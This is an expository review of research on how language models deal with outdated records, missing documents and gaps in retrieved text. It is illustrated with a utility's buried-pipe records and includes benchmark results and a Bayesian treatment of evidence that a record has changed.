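A search often returns the outdated document along with its replacement. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this situation. They compared successive snapshots of Wikipedia, picked sentences whose facts had changed, and had a language model write questions that each had a current and an outdated answer. A correct reply scored 1, an admission of uncertainty 0, and a wrong or misleading reply −1.

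With one current passage and several irrelevant ones, Llama-3.1-70B scored about 88 out of 100 on average. Adding a single outdated passage cut the score to between 64 and 73, depending on the number of irrelevant passages. Irrelevant passages alone lowered the score by less than 2 points. An outdated passage is much more distracting because it looks like an answer to the question.

The prompt included the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to prefer the most current information. The models did not follow that instruction consistently, because their scores depended on the order of the passages. With one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 84 when the newer passage came first and 61 when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better when the newer passage came last, scoring 62 compared with 8 when it came first. A developer who tests only one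 order could badly misjudge a model.

In the result closest to Mill Street, the models often gave confident wrong answers when a search found only outdated text. They admitted uncertainty more often when the search found nothing relevant.

Many official documents remain correct for their own period, unlike Wikipedia pages, where new facts overwrite old ones. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, tested nine models on 644 Bangladeshi customs documents, in which later orders amend earlier ones. When given the source documents, the best model correctly answered 88% of questions about a single order and 75% of those that required working out which version applied on a given date. In the hardest task, questions began by confidently stating the wrong version, and no model answered more than 28% correctly, even with the right documents supplied. There were only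 116 such questions, and a reply with the right rule but a wrong date could earn nothing. The low score still matters for engineers, who may well begin a question by stating what they believe the pipe is made of.

### Recognising an outdated document and following it anyway

To flag an outdated document, a model must notice the problem and then act on it, and models can do one without the other. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues showed the two small models the current and old recommendations for each of the 87 medical reversals, one at a time and with dates, and asked them to label each recommendation current, superseded or uncertain.

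Qwen2.5-7B labelled 86 of the 87 current recommendations as current. It labelled 1 of the old ones as superseded, 76 as uncertain and 10 as current. Llama-3.1-8B labelled every old recommendation as superseded, but also 39 of the current ones. If every label except "current" counts as a flag, Qwen missed 10 old recommendations and wrongly flagged 1 current one, while Llama missed none and wrongly flagged 39.

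The researchers rightly stress that Qwen did not identify the actual replacement. But "uncertain" would be good enough for sending somebody to check a pipe, so Qwen's result is quite encouraging. However, Qwen may have judged the cards mainly by age, which would not help it distinguish between two cards from 1948, one right and one wrong.

These labels often did not carry over into the answers. When asked the medical question itself, Qwen failed to give the current answer on 36 of the 49 questions whose old document it had labeled uncertain, and Llama failed on 35 of the 53 whose document it had labeled superseded. Both models had been told to follow the document, and the labels came from a separate prompt, so neither model ignored a warning it had just written. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will flag an outdated document while answering a question just because it does so when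 asked about the document.

Ouyang and colleagues found something similar when the model was given both the current and the outdated passage. Llama-3.1-70B gave wrong or misleading answers 4% of the time when it identified both passages correctly, 23% when it identified only the current one, and 36% when it identified only the outdated one. Detecting that a record is outdated is of limited use if the model can't tell what should replace it, as is usually the case with a buried pipe. The safe reply is then to flag the problem, but the question-answering prompts in these experiments didn't include that instruction.

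### From guidelines to pipes

The poisoning rate cannot be calculated for Mill Street. It counts only questions that the model can answer without the document, and without the document a model could only guess what a particular house's service line is made of. Even a correct guess of "copper" would not count, so the rate's denominator would be zero.

Models probably follow outdated documents more often when they have no prior knowledge of the subject than they did in the medical tests, where the document contradicted something the model knew. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with a single document that contradicted a fact, and in nearly every case they followed the document at least 95% of the time, however well known the fact was. The exception was a Llama model, whose rate fell to 72% for famous facts. These rates are much higher than the 30% and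 37% in the stale-document study, so the exact figure depends on the set-up. But where prior knowledge made a difference, it made the model less likely to follow the document, and a model has no prior knowledge of a particular pipe.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested this more directly. In one set of tasks, a model had to act on something it could learn only from a stored note, such as which airline a user usually takes. Four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters followed an outdated note 92–100% of the time. This was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt cast doubt on the note and the models had to choose one of three options. The test also fairly represents an assistant that has one old record and is not allowed to express doubt.

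The applicability gap is easier to adapt to pipes. A developer could keep the card fixed and add or remove evidence that should cast doubt on it, such as a note of the 1987 works. If the assistant flagged 70% of cards with the note and 10% without it, the gap would be 0.6. An assistant that flags every card, or none, would again score 0. The test doesn't depend on the model's own knowledge, but it requires pairs of cases in which the added evidence bears on the card.

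Dates can also mislead a model that has better evidence. In another set of tasks, Hu and Ramachandran put the correct current value in the prompt beside the outdated note. The two larger models ignored the outdated note in its plain form. But when the researchers made it look newer than the current value, the largest model followed it in up to 100% of cases. Dating the note one day later was enough to cause this, and the larger models had read the dates correctly. Presenting the same text as a document instead of a stored note did not make it safer.

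Utilities create misleading dates of this kind whenever they copy old records. Suppose a clerk typed the 1948 card into a digital register in 1995, and the register dates the entry 1995. A model that uses the newest source would then choose "copper" over the 1987 note, even though the entry contains no information from after 1948.

Scanning a document adds another date. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the date a question asks about, the date a text was last revised and the date someone collected a copy. The researchers gave models an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and swapped only the collection dates, so that one version or the other appeared to have been collected on the date the question asked about. In five open models, accuracy fell by 38 to 51 percentage points when the older version had that date.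 Telling the models not to choose by collection date barely helped. The effect was at most about 6 points when both collection dates were months away from the date in the question. An outdated card scanned for today's job is therefore more likely to mislead these models than one scanned years ago.

### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are old by late 2026 standards. GPT-5.5 is the newest in the stale-document study, and nobody appears to have repeated its main test on the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. Oh and colleagues did test GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which performed much better than the older models. Swapping the collection dates lowered their accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by at most 2.3 points. On invented records, which neither model could know from training, both were right every time at high reasoning effort. At low effort Claude lost 14 points,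 mostly because it gave longer answers or mentioned both values. It gave the outdated value alone in one of 256 replies.

These results suggest that the newest models are much better at choosing between two versions when they are given both and the revision dates are correct. The results don't show what the same models do when given only an outdated card.

An official-looking but incomplete register can also make models worse at noticing that a document is outdated. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked models to review answers that cited internet standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. The models saw the opening summaries of both standards, but no sentence saying that one replaced the other. Of 24 answers that cited a replaced standard, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught 23, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. The researchers then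 deleted the record of the replacement from a register, so that it listed the old standard as "in force", and showed the models that entry as well. With the entry added, GPT-5.5 and Claude each caught 9, and Gemini caught 1.

Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, did not help. Presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the register was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches in these three models. Both changes also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

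A utility's register could easily have the same effect. If it lists the Mill Street line as "active, copper" because nobody entered the 1987 works, an assistant may trust that status over a contract that suggests otherwise. The assistant would also have more trouble connecting the contract to the card than connecting a standard to its successor. Every update that the models wrongly flagged had almost the same title as the older standard, and Shah and colleagues suspect that the models treat resemblance as a sign of replacement. A contract for renewing pipes along a whole street looks nothing like a card for one house, so 23 out of 24 is probably too high an estimate for pipe records.

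## Measuring what a model does with a gap in the record

An outdated card at least contains an entry that a model can check. A gap may leave it nothing to check, so its ability to detect the gap depends largely on whether anything in the text shows that information is missing.

| Kind of gap | Example | What the model receives | A good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible gap | The material box on the card for 14 Mill Street is blank. | The label "material" with nothing after it | The card gives no material. |
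| Silent omission | A floor plan leaves out a wall. | A plan that looks complete | The plan shows no wall here, but it may not show every wall. |
| Missing document | The search returns cards for the neighbours but none for No. 14. | Text about similar pipes | The search found no card for this house. |

Silent omissions are the hardest to notice because nothing in the text marks them. If a plan leaves out a wall, the model receives the same input as if the wall did not exist. The model can suspect the omission only by comparing the plan with something else, such as another drawing or general knowledge of what buildings contain.

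### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a much easier version of this problem. They gave 14 models a complete document together with a copy from which they had deleted about a tenth of the lines, and asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 test cases used poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. The score was

$F_1 = \dfrac{2PR}{P+R}$

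where $P$ is the share of the lines a model listed that really were missing, and $R$ is the share of the missing lines that it listed. If a poem has lost 10 lines and a model lists 12, of which 8 are right, its score is 73%.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%, and GPT-4o averaged 42%. On the code changes, no model scored above 40%. A simple program could compare the two texts without error, so a current model that can write and run code would probably do well. But the model would still need the complete document, which an engineer with an incomplete plan doesn't have.

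Models were much better at finding added lines than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems, the three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%, compared with between 30% and 74% on deleted lines. The comparison is a little unfair, since lines from Harry Potter stand out in a poem.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the tokens in its input to produce the next one. A deleted line leaves no token to weigh. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67% to 83% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36% to 52% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40% to 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where to look, which would help any reader. Either way, a clerk who writes "not recorded" makes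 a gap easier to find than one who leaves the line out.

More recent work tests models without the complete copy. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked models to check a doctor's note against a transcript of the consultation. Each of their 500 pairs contained a sound note and a version with one fact removed, added or altered. Across eight ways of instructing it, a GPT model gave the flawed note the lower score 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one had been removed. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would achieve 50%. A Gemini model showed the same difference. The GPT model answered without extended reasoning, so its results may understate what a slower, more expensive check could find.

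Rewording the question "is anything missing?" barely helped. The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but two versions of this method still missed most omissions. One flagged 25% of the notes with omissions and 3% of the complete notes, and the other flagged 37% and 6%.

An assistant reading a floor plan has no transcript to make such a list from, but it could use a list of things that every building of that kind must have. A house with running water has a service pipe, so a plan without one is incomplete. However, that list would not include a partition that a tenant put up in 1994.

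A more capable model may raise more suspicions without finding more of the real gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) had models review sets of acceptable answers from which some members were missing. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters found the missing members only 10–15% of the time, yet they readily added about one unnecessary item to each complete set. GPT-5.1 added items more readily but was no better at finding the right ones. An assistant that did the same would warn that any plan might be incomplete, which is true but doesn't help a crew decide where to dig.

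### Answering without the document

The simplest way to test how a model handles a missing document is to ask it the same question with and without the document. Samsami and Sayed (2026) did this for construction inspection in *Grounding Large Language Models (LLMs) in Agency Standards*. They wrote 70 questions about seven public documents, including specifications, safety guides and a set of drawings for a bridge in Connecticut. Three inexpensive models answered from memory, then with five retrieved passages, and then with the whole document when it fit.

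When the models answered from memory, 56–64% of their answers scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for accuracy, which the study treats as unacceptable. With retrieved passages, the share fell to 7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models did slightly better with whole documents than with passages, but whole documents used about 35 times as much text. The gain was largest for the bridge drawings, which no model was likely to have memorized.

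An honest refusal also scored 1, the lowest mark, so the 56–64% is not a rate of confabulation. When the researchers asked for the name of the engineer on the second drawing, all three models replied that they could not give it, and all three scored 1. Samsami and Sayed write that the models rarely declined to answer from memory, but at least five of the nine answers from memory that they print are refusals. They recognize that a refusal is the safe kind of failure, but their scoring would be more useful if it counted refusals separately.

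In one example, the models were asked the diameter of the cable that workers tie themselves to. Claude answered 5/8 inch from memory and referred to national standards, but the drawings specify 3/8 inch. Gemini replied that there is no single standard diameter and that it depends on the system's design. Both answers scored 1, although Gemini's was arguably the best one available because the question did not mention the bridge.

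The study's answer key came from the documents, and every question had an answer in one of them. The study is therefore good evidence that documents help when they contain the answer, but it doesn't test what happens when the search returns only related text.

### Related text that doesn't contain the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines when retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. The text is sufficient if the question has some plausible answer given the information in it. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93% of 115 difficult examples without seeing the right answers.

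By design, the definition allows $A'$ to be wrong. A card that lists copper is therefore sufficient even if the pipe is lead, while a card with a blank material box is insufficient. A sufficiency check could work well for catching visible gaps and missing documents, but it would pass every outdated card that looks complete.

In the same study, models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is welcome, since the documents often contained the answer. But when the documents lacked the information needed to answer, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

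They also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text, partly from memory and partly because some questions had only two or three possible answers. The same could easily happen with pipes, because only a few materials are common. A model that guesses from a blank card will sometimes be right, and a test that counts only correct answers would reward it for guessing.

These models are now old, and all of the questions had answers. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 newer models. They used the video game Minecraft because its makers keep adding things to it. They gave the models access to the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and wrote 700 questions that those pages could answer and 300 about features that the wiki documented only later. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The old pages list leather,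 iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but not copper.

Asked how many points copper horse armour provides, Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, made up a figure of 8 points instead of the correct 4. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognized item and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last error premise denial, and count it separately from an honest admission that the answer is missing.

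| Average result | No documents | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admits it lacks the answer | 17% | 56% | 46% |
| Unanswerable: denies that the thing exists | 32% | 14% | 18% |
| Answerable: accuracy of the answers | 24% | 69% | 69% |

Newer and larger models were no more likely to flag that they lacked the answer. After one search, Gemini 3 Flash did so for 71% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 mini for 70%, but Qwen3.5 27B did so for only 16% with its reasoning mode on. Gemma 4 31B reached 83% while attempting 96% of the answerable questions, but it was used to help select the questions, which may have inflated its score. The study did not include the GPT-6 or Claude models.

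Fine-tuning a model to abstain made it admit more gaps but attempt fewer answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B admitted a gap for 89% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 36% for its base model, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

### "There is no such pipe"

Premise denial can be a dangerous mistake when the question is about something underground. Suppose an engineer asks how deep the gas pipe into 14 Mill Street is, and the plan shows only the main in the street. A model can accurately say that the plan shows no gas pipe to the house, but the plan can't support the claim that there is no pipe in the ground. The British safety guide warns against this inference.

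The denial is an error even if it happens to be true, because the model had no adequate reason to make it. To justify it, the model would need a record that somebody had looked, such as a note that a crew exposed the whole frontage and found no gas pipe. A denial also conceals the gap. An engineer who reads "no record found" may send somebody to check, but one who reads "no gas pipe" probably won't. If another program copies the reply into a register, the register gains an entry ruling out a gas pipe, and later readers may trust it.

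Thakur and colleagues ran 13 models with reasoning mode on and off. Without documents, reasoning made 8 of them significantly less likely to admit a gap and none more likely, mostly because admissions turned into denials. With documents, the effect varied by model. The prompt included no warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's information. Telling a utility's assistant that the plans omit house connections might well help, but the study did not test such a warning.

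### More searching can make it worse

In the Minecraft test, letting models search up to two more times reduced admissions from 56% to 46% and hardly improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature, after one search. After searching again, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An assistant that can't find the card for 14 Mill Street could likewise answer from the card for No. 12. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra searches themselves or the extra text caused the drop in admissions.

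Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from about 56% to 69% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from about 54% to 48%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 61% to 28%, while the other eight lost only about 2.5 points on average. When the researchers allowed o4-mini more searches, its accuracy levelled off after about seven, but its abstention kept getting worse.

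The first search improved admissions in the Minecraft test but reduced abstention in Xie and colleagues' study, probably because the questions were of different kinds. Xie and colleagues asked about future events, false assumptions and ambiguous names, and no document could have made those questions answerable as they stood. In the Minecraft test, the answer existed but the document was missing, and a list of the other kinds of armour helped to show the gap. A missing pipe card is more like the Minecraft case, so one good search is probably worth running.

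Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained much more often when the retrieved text contained evidence that the question had no answer. A utility could create such evidence by filing a dated note that staff had looked for the card for No. 14 and not found it. The search could then retrieve that note instead of a neighbour's card.

### What a building's data can answer

Jung (2026), in *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, separates gaps in a building's data from mistakes by the model. The study starts from a building's knowledge graph, a machine-readable description of its rooms, equipment and sensors and how they connect. It then works out which of 76 steps in answering common questions the data could support. With only a temperature sensor, an assistant can report how warm a room is. With the thermostat setting too, it can judge whether the room is too warm, and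 to name the cause it needs further readings, such as the position of the air damper. The ceiling is

$C = \dfrac{\text{steps the data can support}}{76}$

For a simulated large office in Tampa, the data supported 49 steps, which capped the score at 0.64. An agent using Qwen3.8 27B, an open model that runs on local computers, scored 0.62, so missing data limited the result far more than the model did. Across 37 real buildings, the median cap was 0.16, or 12 steps. These were research datasets, so the figure may not be typical, but it suggests that gaps will be common.

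Jung also asked the agent questions that its data could not answer. The agent answered 8 of 128 such questions (6%) when it had only temperature readings, none of 113 when it also had thermostat settings, and none of 90 when it had occupancy data as well. In all 318 cases where it abstained, it named a missing data source, which is the kind of reason a useful flag needs.

In all eight unjustified answers, the agent had no record of the thermostat setting at the time in question, so it gave the design value stored in the graph. That value was correct four times and wrong four times. An assistant makes the same mistake when it reads an as-designed drawing as if it showed the finished building.

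These gaps were fairly easy to notice, because each question asked for something that the agent could look for and not find. The agent did much worse when the missing information was evidence it needed to choose between two explanations. Jung built two pairs of faults that looked identical in the basic data:

| Two possible causes | Reading that separates them |
|---|---|
| A thermostat is off by 1 °C, or somebody changed the schedule by 1 °C. | The scheduled temperature setting |
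| A sensor has drifted by 1 °C, or equipment is adding heat to the room. | The position of the air damper |

Without the reading that distinguished the possible causes, the agent should have abstained, but it named a cause in 48 of 80 attempts. With the reading, it named the right cause in only 33 of 80 attempts and abstained in 24. A fixed rule that checked whether the extra reading had changed would have identified every cause. The agent therefore both overlooked the gap and made poor use of the evidence that filled it. Four scenarios in one simulated building are too few to give a general error rate, but the results are a good reason to test diagnosis separately from simple look-ups.

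The agent also reported gaps that did not exist. Of its 120 failures on 2,380 answerable questions, 44 were abstentions. Most of these occurred because the question gave a room's label and the agent searched only the internal identifiers. An engineer would think the record was missing, and somebody might visit the site to collect a reading that was already on file. A flag that includes what the agent searched for would make such mistakes easier to spot.

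All these scores depend on a strong assumption that Jung states openly: the graph lists every sensor in the building, and every listed sensor exists and records data. The real buildings did not meet this assumption. In 15 of 45 graphs, the listed sensors implied a higher ceiling than the linked data could support. In the eight buildings the study examined closely, a quarter of the linked data series were unusable, and all 104 occupancy sensors had recorded a constant value all year. An assistant that relied on the sensor list would conclude it had occupancy data.

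The study can detect a dead sensor but not a plausible reading from the wrong place, because it calculates the correct answers from the same graph and readings that the agent uses. If a contractor moved a sensor from an office into the corridor and nobody updated the graph, the agent would report the corridor's temperature as the office's, and the test would mark it correct.

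## Finding the signs that a record no longer holds

No flagging system can detect a change that left no trace in the records, as the moved sensor illustrates.

### Two houses with the same documents

Suppose the cards for 14 and 16 Mill Street still match, although a crew has replaced the pipe at No. 14 and left no paperwork. With no other documents, an assistant has to treat the two houses alike. If it flags cards like these with probability $q$, it misses the outdated card with probability $1 - q$ and falsely flags the correct one with probability $q$. The two error rates add up to 1, so a larger model or more training can lower one only by raising the other.

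*When to Trust the BIM* (Zhang, Guo et al., 2026) describes the same problem for a robot that finds its way with a laser scanner and a building information model (BIM), a detailed digital model of the building. In one case, the builders put a room 20 cm from its position in the BIM. In the other, the room matches the BIM, but the robot's estimate of its own position is 20 cm off. The scan and the position estimate are identical in both cases, so no method can be right in both.

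The assistant can still give a useful number. Suppose a share $p$ of cards like these are wrong, and the assistant states a probability $s$ that this one is. If the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is

$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2$,

which is smallest when $s = p$. The best attainable answer is therefore the divergence rate for records of that kind. At 25%, the rate for Flint's "copper" entries, stating 25% gives an average penalty of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for stating that every card is right. To do better, the assistant needs evidence that is more common with wrong cards than with correct ones, or the reverse.

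### What can count as a sign

| Sign | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age and rate of change | The card dates from 1948. | Some pipes stay in place for a century. |
| Later permit or work order | The utility signed a contract in 1987 to renew pipes on the street. | The crew may have skipped this house. |
| Disagreement between sources | A technician's note lists plastic. | The technician may have seen a different part of the line. |
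| Physical or historical impossibility | A register lists lead for a line installed in 1995. | The date may be the mistake, not the material. |
| Missing revision number or date | The revision box on a drawing is empty. | The office may have left it empty on every drawing. |
| New measurement or photograph | A photograph shows plastic pipe at the meter. | The model may misread the photograph. |

An impossible entry is strong evidence that the record is wrong. In San Bruno, California, for example, a gas company's records listed a seamless pipe in a size that no qualified American manufacturer made at the time. An entry that conflicts with a ban is weaker evidence, because people can break bans. New York City banned lead pipes in 1961 and a federal ban followed in 1986, according to *Auditing Recorded Predictive Lead Service-Line Classifications Against Physical Verification* (2026). A lead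 entry for a line installed in 1995 is therefore suspicious, but a copper entry from 1948 is possible.

Under official guidance, a utility may classify a line as "Known Other", without naming its material, if records show construction after 1986. The same study found a group of lines with this classification at buildings about half a century older than that, all with blank installation dates. The missing dates are a good reason to ask what the classification is based on, but the utility may still have supporting records that the published inventory doesn't contain. The blanks also can't help anyone choose between lines within the group, since every line has the same one.

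Later documents are often the most useful signs, but they rarely mention the record they cast doubt on. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this kind of conflict in long conversations with a personal assistant. Sometimes the new statement concerns the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. In other cases the model has to infer a consequence, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. Street works can produce both kinds of conflict. A contract for new service pipes concerns the pipe itself, whereas a plan to widen the road doesn't mention the pipe, but the widening makes its recorded distance from the kerb wrong.

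The benchmark has 400 scenarios with three questions each. One asks directly whether the old fact still holds, one takes it for granted, and one asks for help with a task that depends on it. The best model got 55.2% right. Models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question. The tests included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better.

In some scenarios, the model is supposed to treat strong evidence as proof. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland. A holiday in Arizona would also explain the scorpion and the heat, so a careful reader would consider a move more likely but not certain.

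### From signs to odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of that adjustment. If a card has a probability $p$ of being wrong, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, so 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3. Write $D$ for "the record diverges from the site" and $e$ for a sign. Then

$\dfrac{P(D \mid e)}{P(\text{not } D \mid e)} = \dfrac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \dfrac{P(e \mid D)}{P(e \mid \text{not } D)}$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how often the sign occurs with wrong records divided by how often it occurs with correct ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 makes the record more credible.

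The card for 14 Mill Street starts with a 25% probability of being wrong. An audit might show, to use invented figures, that 40% of wrong cards but only 10% of correct ones are for streets with a later renewal contract. The likelihood ratio is then 4, so if Mill Street has such a contract, the odds that its card is wrong rise from 1/3 to 4/3, which is a probability of 57%.

The assistant then finds a permit to dig up the street in 1987. The permit adds very little evidence because the utility applied for it as a result of the contract. The assistant should therefore compare only cards that already have a contract. If 90% of the wrong cards in that group and 85% of the correct ones also have a permit, the ratio is only 1.06. Across all cards, permits might be three times as common with wrong cards as with correct ones, but using that ratio here would wrongly raise the probability to 80%.

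Finally, a technician's note from 2019 records copper at the meter. Suppose that, among cards with the same contract and permit, 30% of the wrong ones and 90% of the correct ones have such a note. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 1/3.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the card is wrong | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence rate alone | none | 0.33 | 25% |
| Renewal contract, 1987 | 4 | 1.33 | 57% |
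| Digging permit, given the contract | 1.06 | 1.41 | 59% |
| Copper at the meter, given both | 0.33 | 0.47 | 32% |

The note doesn't lower the probability further because, as in Flint, a wrong "copper" entry may still be correct for the part of the line nearest the house.

Dependent signs are a particular danger with retrieval. A search may return the 1948 card, a register entry typed from it and a map drawn from the register. All three list copper, but they are one piece of evidence, and a model that counts them as three will be far too confident.

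Not finding a sign is also evidence. If the assistant finds no renewal contract, the ratio is 0.6/0.9, and the probability that the card is wrong falls from 25% to 18%. The 17.5% of cards with a contract have a 57% chance of being wrong and the other 82.5% have an 18% chance, so the average is still 25%. The signs help crews decide where to dig, but don't change how many cards are wrong overall. The drop to 18% is justified only if the search would have found a contract had there been one.

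The ratios are uncertain because they come from a limited number of inspections. Suppose an audit of 341 lines finds 17 wrong entries, of which 7 have a renewal contract, compared with 32 of the 324 correct ones. The estimated ratio is again about 4, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 8. The contract could therefore raise a starting probability of 25% to anywhere from 42% to 73%. An assistant that reports "57%" without a range would claim more precision than the audit supports.

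### Age and the chance of change

Age needs separate treatment because its effect depends on how quickly things change. Statisticians describe this with the hazard, the rate at which things that have lasted to a given age then fail or change. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of computer hard drives, gives the standard formula for the share that survives to age $t$:

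$S(t) = e^{-H(t)}$

where $H(t)$ is the hazard added up from age 0 to $t$. If the hazard is a constant $h$ per year, this becomes $S(t) = e^{-ht}$.

Suppose that things of some kind change at a constant rate of 8% a year. After ten years, about 45% remain unaltered ($e^{-0.08 \times 10} = 0.449$). The 8% is an invented figure that might be plausible for partitions in rented offices but would be far too high for buried pipes.

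For records, the formula should count only unrecorded changes, since only those make a record outdated, and it should allow for records that were wrong from the start. If a share $w$ of records was wrong initially and unrecorded changes occur at a rate $h$, the chance that a record still holds after $t$ years is roughly $(1-w)e^{-ht}$. With $w = 5\%$ and $h = 0.3\%$ a year, a card from 1948 has about a 75% chance of being right in 2026, which gives the 25% divergence rate. An audit of cards from the 1940s already reflects their age, so an assistant that starts from its result shouldn't raise the estimate again because the card is old.

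The assumption of a constant hazard may also be wrong. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/\tau)^\kappa}$, to facts from Wikipedia and from computer-generated patient records. Here $\tau$ sets the time scale, and a $\kappa$ below 1 means that the hazard falls with age. $\kappa$ was below 1 in every group of Wikipedia facts that had any changes and in nine of ten groups of patient data. If 45% of facts are unchanged after ten years, a constant hazard implies that 4% will be unchanged after 40 years, whereas $\kappa = 0.5$ implies 20%.

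Mixed groups probably explain part of this pattern. If some owners renovate often and others never do, then over time a larger share of the unaltered houses belongs to owners who never renovate. Pipes may behave differently because corrosion makes old ones more likely to need replacement. Karhade also counted a substantially reworded Wikipedia passage as a change, so the fitted rates are weak evidence about physical things.

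Penalising all facts for age at the same rate can be worse than ignoring age. In Karhade's test on artificial data, a search system that did this scored 0.015 on a standard ranking measure, compared with 0.274 for a system that ignored dates. The penalty pushed facts that never change down the ranking. Learning separate rates raised the score to 0.260, which is still no better on that measure than ignoring dates.

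Rates can also change over time. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026) compared stored household records with North Carolina's voter rolls. Its measure of how current the records remained after two years fell from 0.731 for records built in 2008 to 0.660 for those built in 2024. People move house more often than utilities replace pipes, but a rate from an old audit may also become outdated.

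### Predicting how long a fact stays true

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, introduced the task of predicting how long a fact will remain true. They trained a small language model on dated facts from a knowledge base and on news reports that mentioned durations. It predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for a baseline that always guessed the average duration.

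They then used the predictions to lower the confidence of question-answering systems:

$c_m = c \times P(d \geq m)$

where $c$ is the original confidence, $d$ the fact's duration and $m$ the time since the system's training data. The second factor plays the same role as the survival function. On 322 questions, about half of which had new answers three years later, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.265 to 0.131 in one system and from 0.433 to 0.235 in another.

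Most of that gain didn't depend on knowing which facts would change. When Zhang and Choi instead lowered every answer's confidence by the average reduction, the gaps still fell to 0.180 and 0.259. Predicting individual durations hardly improved the systems' ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The method also ignored when a fact had begun, so it treated a four-year term the same in its first month as in its last.

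Zhang and Choi asked GPT-4 the same questions, and it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of the rest. A refusal was therefore only 1.2 times as likely when the answer had changed, which would raise a 25% probability of change to 29%.

Later studies tested whether models can distinguish changeable facts from permanent ones. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found that six models differed in their confidence and internal representations for the two kinds. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) confirmed that models are less accurate on changeable facts. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to sort questions into the two kinds. It scored 0.906 out of 1, compared with 0.875 for the best general model they prompted. A model's own uncertainty was a poor guide to which kind a question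 was, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35. *Chronocept* (2025) replaced the two categories with a curve showing when a statement is likely to hold.

These methods estimate what usually happens to facts of a certain type. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues tried to detect whether a particular fact had changed since a model's training data ended (*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, 2026). They used 1,342 public facts, such as who coaches a team or owns a company. Their baseline was the constant-hazard formula, $1 - e^{-\rho t}$, with $\rho$ taken from how often the fact had changed before. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal values.

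For facts with earlier changes, the probe gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline. For facts with no earlier change, the figures were 78% for the probe and 50% for the baseline, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers could check only a fifth of the answers, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones and the baseline found 49%.

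This is consistent with the argument about identical documents, because public facts leave traces in the training text. The probe did noticeably worse on facts with few dated mentions in that text, and a service line on Mill Street has practically no mentions. The baseline's failure is more relevant to utilities, since most pipes have no recorded change to calculate a rate from. A utility would have to estimate the rate from groups of similar pipes.

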